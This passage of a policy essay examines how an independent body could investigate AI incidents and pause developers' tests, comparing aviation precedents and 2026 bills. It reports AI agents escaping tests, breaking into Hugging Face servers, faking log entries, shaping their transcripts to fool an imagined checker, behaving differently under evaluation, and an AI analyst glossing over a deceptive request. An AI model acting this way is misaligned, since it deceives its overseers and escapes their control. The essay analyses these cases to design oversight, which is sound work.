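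If a regulator and an oversight body both relied on the same AI model, they could agree with each other and both be wrong, because the second opinion would not be independent. One of the researchers' AI analysts glossed over an agent's deceptive request to change Hugging Face's code. The researchers then asked another analyst, using the same model, to review the incident. It replied that the first might have made the request sound too worrying, because the agent had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents taking part in the attack.

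This kind of dependence is older than AI. The NTSB borrows engineers from Boeing, and the FAA accepted Boeing's assumptions about pilots. Laws and funding can reduce it in AI, as they do in aviation, by giving the oversight body compulsory access, permanent specialists and computers it controls.

Investigators' use of AI could be expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. If a body's 60 investigators each used that much on 250 working days a year, the annual bill would be $36 million, as much as the entire budget estimated earlier for a body of that size. Investigators might need less, and the body could negotiate a discount, but preferably not with a company it is investigating.

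If the best AI tools stay inside the companies for months before release, outsiders will be examining each developer's work with worse tools than the developer used to produce it, and money cannot easily fix that. Anthropic's staff told METR that with the company's best internal model they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with an older model. People are poor judges of their own productivity, so the figure is weak evidence.

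Secrecy widens the gap. METR had deep access to Anthropic for that study, yet METR says in its public report that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of what might slow progress down. A regulator reading the public version would have to take METR's word for part of the argument. This failure comes from contract terms, which a statute could change.

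### The model may behave differently under test

Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that making a company open its files stops working as a remedy once a model can detect that it is being tested. He compares six ways of governing AI. At one end is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its method is a trade secret, but it is simple enough that any statistician could check it if the owner disclosed it. At the other end are frontier models that adjust their behaviour during evaluations. Investigators could have every file on such a model and still not know how it behaves when it does not detect a test.

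Rost acknowledges that he cannot tell whether capability or weak institutions cause the trouble, because the most capable systems in his comparison also have the weakest rules. Developers govern these systems largely through voluntary commitments. Rost made all the ratings himself and offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

The Hugging Face transcripts support part of his argument. The agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that would prove they had completed their tasks. They did not simply submit the codes, because they believed a checker would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a code improperly. Some warned newcomers not to look at the codes, so that the newcomers' records would stay clean. OpenAI was not running any such check, but the agents had still shaped the evidence to suit a reader they imagined, and they might do the same for an investigator.

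This problem is mainly technical. A model that recognises tests today would go on recognising them even if progress slowed, and a subpoena could obtain the record without making it reliable. Faster progress makes the problem worse, because a method that exposes this behaviour in one model may fail on the next.

Investigators have an advantage over people who only run tests, because they can study what a model did when it could reach real servers. They can also compare two sets of records when the model could not easily alter both, as Wijk and colleagues did when they matched messages on the agents' board to the transcripts. The federal practices call for tamper-resistant logs, which would make these comparisons more reliable. A law could require every developer to keep such logs.

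### The training pauses of 2026

Developers can act much faster than any investigator can advise them. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 without being ordered to. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and asked an outside chatbot questions. By 25 September, OpenAI had stopped that training run and announced a much wider pause. By comparison, the FAA has 90 days to reply to an NTSB recommendation.

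| Pause | What the company stopped | When work could resume |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early July | Some evaluations, after agents gained control of the software store | 7 July, when OpenAI approved a restart |
| OpenAI, August | Training to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | After two weeks; 28 August for the largest run |
| Anthropic, by 31 August | External cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | After several weeks |
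| OpenAI, late September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | When OpenAI is confident that it has additional safeguards |

These pauses are some evidence that advice can be useful even when nobody can order a company to follow it. Companies sometimes stop when they see good evidence of danger, though in these cases the evidence came mostly from the companies themselves. They also had reasons besides safety to stop, because senators, customers and journalists were watching.

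But each company decided what to stop, and outsiders could not easily tell how much work had stopped. Anthropic finished training one of its unreleased models in August or September and another in September or October, so its pause cannot have covered all training. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of AI agents grew by 62% between September and October, so the September pause either was short or did not affect most everyday work. News agencies also gave different reasons for that pause. Press Trust of India reported the chatbot incident as the trigger, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

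The companies also decided when to start again, and they had strong reasons to hurry. In February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind, at least where it had no significant lead over a competitor. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not. A company that stops alone loses ground to those that continue, and Anthropic, which has since sold shares to the public, also has new investors to satisfy.

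Short pauses also don't give investigators much time. If OpenAI had stopped all progress for two weeks in August, investigators would have gained about 3% of the NTSB's 15 months, and OpenAI would have given up about 8% growth at the four-month pace.

The pause in early July shows what can go wrong when the company alone decides when a pause ends. OpenAI approved the restart without understanding the message boards, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. An outside investigator might have asked what the agents had been writing to one another, but nobody had told the public or Hugging Face that OpenAI was deciding whether to restart.

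## Adding speed and force without creating a second regulator

When OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July 2026, nobody outside the company had a chance to object. Five changes to an ordinary advisory body could give outsiders that chance. They range from quicker advice to a power to pause a test for a few days. The more forceful the change, the more it reduces either the body's independence or the regulator's control over its own specialists.

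### Interim recommendations within days

Investigators can suggest a precaution before they know why something happened. Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires them to recommend urgent preventive action at any stage of an investigation. The NTSB did so after the collision near Washington, although it took about six weeks.

An AI oversight body could move faster if its founding law set a lower standard of proof for interim recommendations. The body could then recommend a precaution that is easy to reverse as soon as it had evidence of a current danger. Investigators with a copy of the software store that OpenAI took offline on 5 July could have advised the company to read the agents' messages before restarting, without having to explain why the agents had written them.

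Quick advice will sometimes be wrong. The outside researchers at OpenAI learned only on their third visit that agents had faked some log entries, so advice based on the earlier material could have relied too heavily on the logs. The body may also cling to an early guess because it has published it, which would make its final report less independent. To limit both problems, investigators should state how sure they are of each interim recommendation, and the recommendation should expire after 60 days unless the members renew it on fuller evidence.

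### Staff inside the developer before an incident

Investigators who arrive after an incident spend their first days learning how the developer's systems work. With a standing right of access, the body's staff could read logs, run tests and attend safety meetings before an incident occurs. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to supervise AI agents or intervene in what they do. An audit advocate in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says models are also getting harder to interpret. Staff who had watched a model for months would at least know how it normally behaves.

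The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can already station inspectors at the Energy Department's weapons sites, and it publishes their weekly reports.

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. A company can withdraw a voluntary pledge, or limit what the evaluators publish, as Anthropic did with METR's report. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from two House Democrats and a Republican, would require developers to host government evaluators, who would test models before the company uses or releases them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, in *The strongest AI bills yet*). Those evaluators would work for the regulator, so an oversight body would still need its own access to check them.

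Resident staff can grow too close to the people they watch. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors after seven years at most, and an AI body should probably move its staff sooner. A more awkward problem arises if a resident saw the agents' message boards in May and thought them harmless, because the body would then have to investigate its own employee's judgement. Separating investigators from regulators was meant to avoid that conflict. Residents should therefore not work on investigations of the company where they are stationed, and each report should disclose what they knew.

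Four residents at each of six developers would cost about $7.8 million a year at the NTSB's average cost per employee. Paying each of them $250,000 more to compete with developers' salaries would bring the total to about $14 million.

### Adopt the advice or publish reasons

Ordinary duties to respond allow between 45 and 180 days. For interim recommendations, the law could give the regulator ten days to carry them out or publish its reasons for refusing.

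American financial regulators already have a slower version of this rule. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of senior regulators, can recommend that an agency adopt tougher standards. The agency must impose them, impose similar ones that the council accepts, or explain its refusal in writing within 90 days. In August 2012 the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission dropped a plan to make money market funds safer, because three of the five commissioners opposed it. That November the council proposed a formal recommendation. The commission adopted new rules in July 2014, before the council had finalized its recommendation. The prospect of having to justify inaction seems to have helped, though other pressures also played a part.

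The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, includes a much faster exchange. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess how they manage catastrophic risks. If new information overturned an earlier assessment, the verifier would have seven days to report this to the developer and the Commerce Department. The developer would then have seven days to describe its repairs, and the verifier another seven to judge whether they were adequate. The Commerce Department would receive the developer's response and the verifier's opinion within 21 days after the developer received the report.

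Ten days is too short for a regulator to test a complicated remedy. Its officials may adopt advice they doubt because a public refusal looks riskier, and the investigators would then, in practice, be making policy. Letting the regulator choose a different measure with the same effect, as the financial rule does, would reduce this danger. The body should also use the ten-day rule sparingly, because each reply takes the regulator's few specialists away from other work.

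### A finding that starts the regulator's powers

A regulator can explain its refusal and still not investigate the danger. The EU's AI Act gives outside experts a way to prompt an investigation. Under Article 68, the Commission selects independent experts for a scientific panel. Article 90 lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model falls under the Act's stricter rules for systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons.

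The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model and, to do so, demand access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. The panel cannot compel evidence, but it can ask the Commission to request information from a developer on its behalf.

Under Article 90, the Commission "may" act on an alert but does not have to. An alert does make it harder for the Commission to claim that it did not know. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would only have to consider it. The emergency power would cover every frontier developer, but compulsory referrals would come only from verifiers of the largest ones, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three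 years.

A stronger rule would require the regulator to open a case when it receives a finding from the oversight body, and to decide within 72 hours whether to impose an emergency measure. The regulator would still make the decision, but it would no longer control the timing. If findings came too often, its staff would spend their time responding to them instead of looking for dangers the body had missed.

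The people who raise alarms also have incentives. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair. This encourages verifiers to issue warnings, perhaps too many, but they also have a reason to stay quiet because developers hire them. A publicly funded oversight body avoids that pressure to stay quiet, though its members will still fear blame for a missed disaster more than for a false alarm.

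### A stop that expires

The most forceful remedy is to let the body itself halt a dangerous activity for a few days. American employment law offers a close precedent. The Office of Special Counsel, which investigates the mistreatment of federal whistleblowers, can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board to suspend a dismissal for 45 days. A board member must grant the request within three working days unless the member finds it inappropriate. In March 2025, at the office's request, the board suspended more than 5,000 dismissals at the Department of Agriculture. President Trump had already dismissed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, who was still in office only because a court had reinstated him.

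For AI, a stop of this kind would need tight limits:

- At least three of the five members vote for it and put their evidence in writing.
- The danger is current, and waiting for the regulator would risk serious harm to people outside the company.
- The stop covers one activity at one developer, such as tests in which agents have a live internet connection.
- It lapses after 72 hours unless the regulator confirms it, and the body cannot repeat it on the same evidence.
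- The developer can go to a judge immediately.

### Two bills that would let officials stop a model

Two House bills from 23 July would give the power to order a halt to a cabinet secretary instead of an investigator. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) is the main source here for the details of the AI Kill Switch Act.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | AI Kill Switch Act |
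|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence and the Commerce Secretary |
| Danger required | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Possible triggers include an AI hiding its capabilities, evading shutdown or escaping control; at least 10 deaths; or $100 million in economic damage |
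| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Not covered |
| Civil penalty | Up to $10 million a day for each violation | Up to $20 million a day |

The FRONTIER Act would require little evidence for a provisional order and more for a final one. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent. That order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding with its factual basis. It would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. A model could therefore stay shut down for up to 135 days on a single full finding. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it would more than double for rival models in that time.

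The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and show that adequate evidence supported the order. But the Secretary would also choose the hearing officer. Until there was a final order, courts could review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. A federal court in Washington could overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Politico does not mention a hearing or appeal under the Kill Switch Act, although general US administrative law would normally let a developer challenge a shutdown order in court. Much of the evidence would presumably come from the incident reports that the bill requires from companies.

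It is unclear whether either bill would have stopped OpenAI's restart in July. The FRONTIER Act covers unreleased models, but to use it, officials would have had to foresee a catastrophe from agents then known mainly for breaking into a software store. The Kill Switch Act sets a lower threshold but excludes structured tests. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes private verification and supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to have tools for making companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. An oversight body's recommendations could partly meet that need.

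One clause in the FRONTIER Act could hinder urgent recommendations. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), any federal actor could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency section. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting development and lets a developer sue over it. A company could argue that an urgent recommendation to pause is such an action. A law creating an oversight body should therefore explicitly exempt recommendations, and if the body can order a stop, the law must refer expressly to the emergency section.

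Neither bill is law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September the bill's lead Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, still hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By 4 December Trahan had a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim and colleagues note that it keeps a power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version and the Kill Switch Act both lapse on 3 January 2027.

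Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists mandatory kill switches among the ideas with support in both parties. President Trump could still veto them. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Even a united Democratic party would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, based on Lau and colleagues' seat counts.

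The SAFE AI Act would also give the Commerce Secretary a halting power almost immediately, but most of its other measures would wait 18 months. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time. The draft would eventually let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a developer's models improve. Such a limit could also help a slow overseer keep up, but only a regulator could impose it.

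### Ninety days under two sets of rules

Suppose AI agents escape from a developer's test and plant code on a hosting company's servers. The developer notices the next day, stops the test and plans to restart on day 5. The country's regulator can halt tests. Under ordinary rules, the oversight body takes six weeks to issue its first advice, and the regulator has 90 days to reply.

| Day | Ordinary advisory rules | Who decides | With all five repairs | Who decides |
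|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test stops | Developer | Test stops; the body's resident staff see the alert | Developer |
| 3 | The body learns of the incident and opens a case | Oversight body | The body advises against restarting until someone has read the agents' messages | Oversight body |
| 5 | Test restarts | Developer | Developer rejects the advice; the body orders a 72-hour stop | Oversight body |
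| 8 | Test continues | Developer | Regulator extends the stop for 30 days but allows offline tests | Regulator |
| 13 | Test continues | Developer | Regulator publishes its reasons for not following the advice in full | Regulator |
| 38 | Test continues | Developer | Stop lapses after the developer shows that the isolation works | Regulator |
| 42 | First interim recommendation | Oversight body | Investigation continues | Oversight body |
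| 90 | Regulator has 42 days left to reply | Regulator | The body publishes its factual findings; analysis continues | Oversight body |

For the first six weeks under ordinary rules, the developer alone decides whether to test. With the repairs, the oversight body makes that decision for three days, and then the regulator does. If the regulator had found no danger on day 8, the developer would have lost three days of one test.

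To meet the faster timetable, the regulator would need specialists on call at weekends. Without them, it would either extend every stop without reviewing it or let every stop lapse. The timetable also depends on someone noticing the escape. If that took 72 days, as it did with Anthropic's false police tip, both columns would be almost empty until day 72, unless resident staff spotted the escape sooner.

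### What false alarms would cost

Even a careful body would stop many harmless activities, because few incidents lead to serious harm. Suppose it hears of 90 incidents a year, and three of them involve activities that would soon cause serious harm if nobody intervened. If it stops 80% of the dangerous activities and 10% of the others, it will order about 11 stops a year, and almost nine will be false alarms.

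Only about 22% of stops would then prevent anything. If each stop costs $5 million, the power pays for itself only if a justified stop prevents more than about $23 million of harm on average. Stopping a released product is much more expensive. A model that earns $20 billion a year would lose about $164 million during a three-day stop, so a justified stop would have to prevent about $760 million of harm. These rates are invented, but they suggest that the body's stopping power should cover tests and internal use, and decisions about products should stay with the regulator.

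The harm goes beyond lost revenue. A hospital whose software depends on a model could lose access to it without notice, through no fault of its own. Foreign customers may switch to suppliers whose models the US government cannot turn off. Politico cites a July Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back against talk of an American "kill switch".

Justified stops are expensive too. The day after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 Boeing 737 MAX 9s, most of them for about three weeks. Boeing later paid Alaska about $160 million in compensation. Airlines found loose bolts on other aircraft, so few people called the grounding a mistake. An AI regulator may find no evidence as visible as a loose bolt, and critics could call a successful stop a false alarm because the harm never happened.

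### A regulator in all but name?

Critics of a stopping power can argue that the regulator's confirmation would be a formality. An official who lifts a stop just before a disaster may lose her job, while one who extends a needless stop mostly costs a company money. Officials will tend to extend stops, so in practice the body's vote will decide whether a stop continues. A developer about to launch a product might also accept almost any condition to avoid a stop, so investigators could set safety rules in private negotiations.

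The power to halt a project or test could also damage investigations. Engineers would be more guarded with investigators who had that power, and a body that had stopped a test would have an incentive to conclude that the test was dangerous. In the United States, the body's members would probably also lose their protection against dismissal because of *Trump v. Slaughter*.

Supporters can reply that a power that expires in three days is different in kind from regulation. The body could not write a rule, impose a fine or set the terms for restarting. Police officers can similarly arrest a suspect without becoming judges, because the law makes them release the suspect or go to court soon afterwards. Supporters can also argue that a body that can only publish a warning might be unable to prevent the harm.

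Both arguments depend on what the regulator does, which outsiders can check. If the regulator confirms 19 out of 20 stops unchanged, the oversight body has become a regulator, whatever the statute calls it. The same is true if its investigators write the conditions for restarting. If the regulator often narrows or lifts stops and gives reasons, the separation is working.

A rule modeled on the whistleblower law could keep most of the speed while weakening the separation less. The oversight body would send the regulator its finding, and a stop would begin after 72 hours only if the regulator had not decided by then. The regulator could prevent the automatic stop by deciding on time, so investigators would gain power only when it failed to act. The activity could continue during those three days. In July, a clock that started with OpenAI's restart on the 7th would have run out on the 10th,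 barely before the agents first got into a Hugging Face server early on the 11th.

Once the agents were inside, only the developer could have stopped them in time, and only if it had noticed and had a shutdown control ready. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to build such controls.
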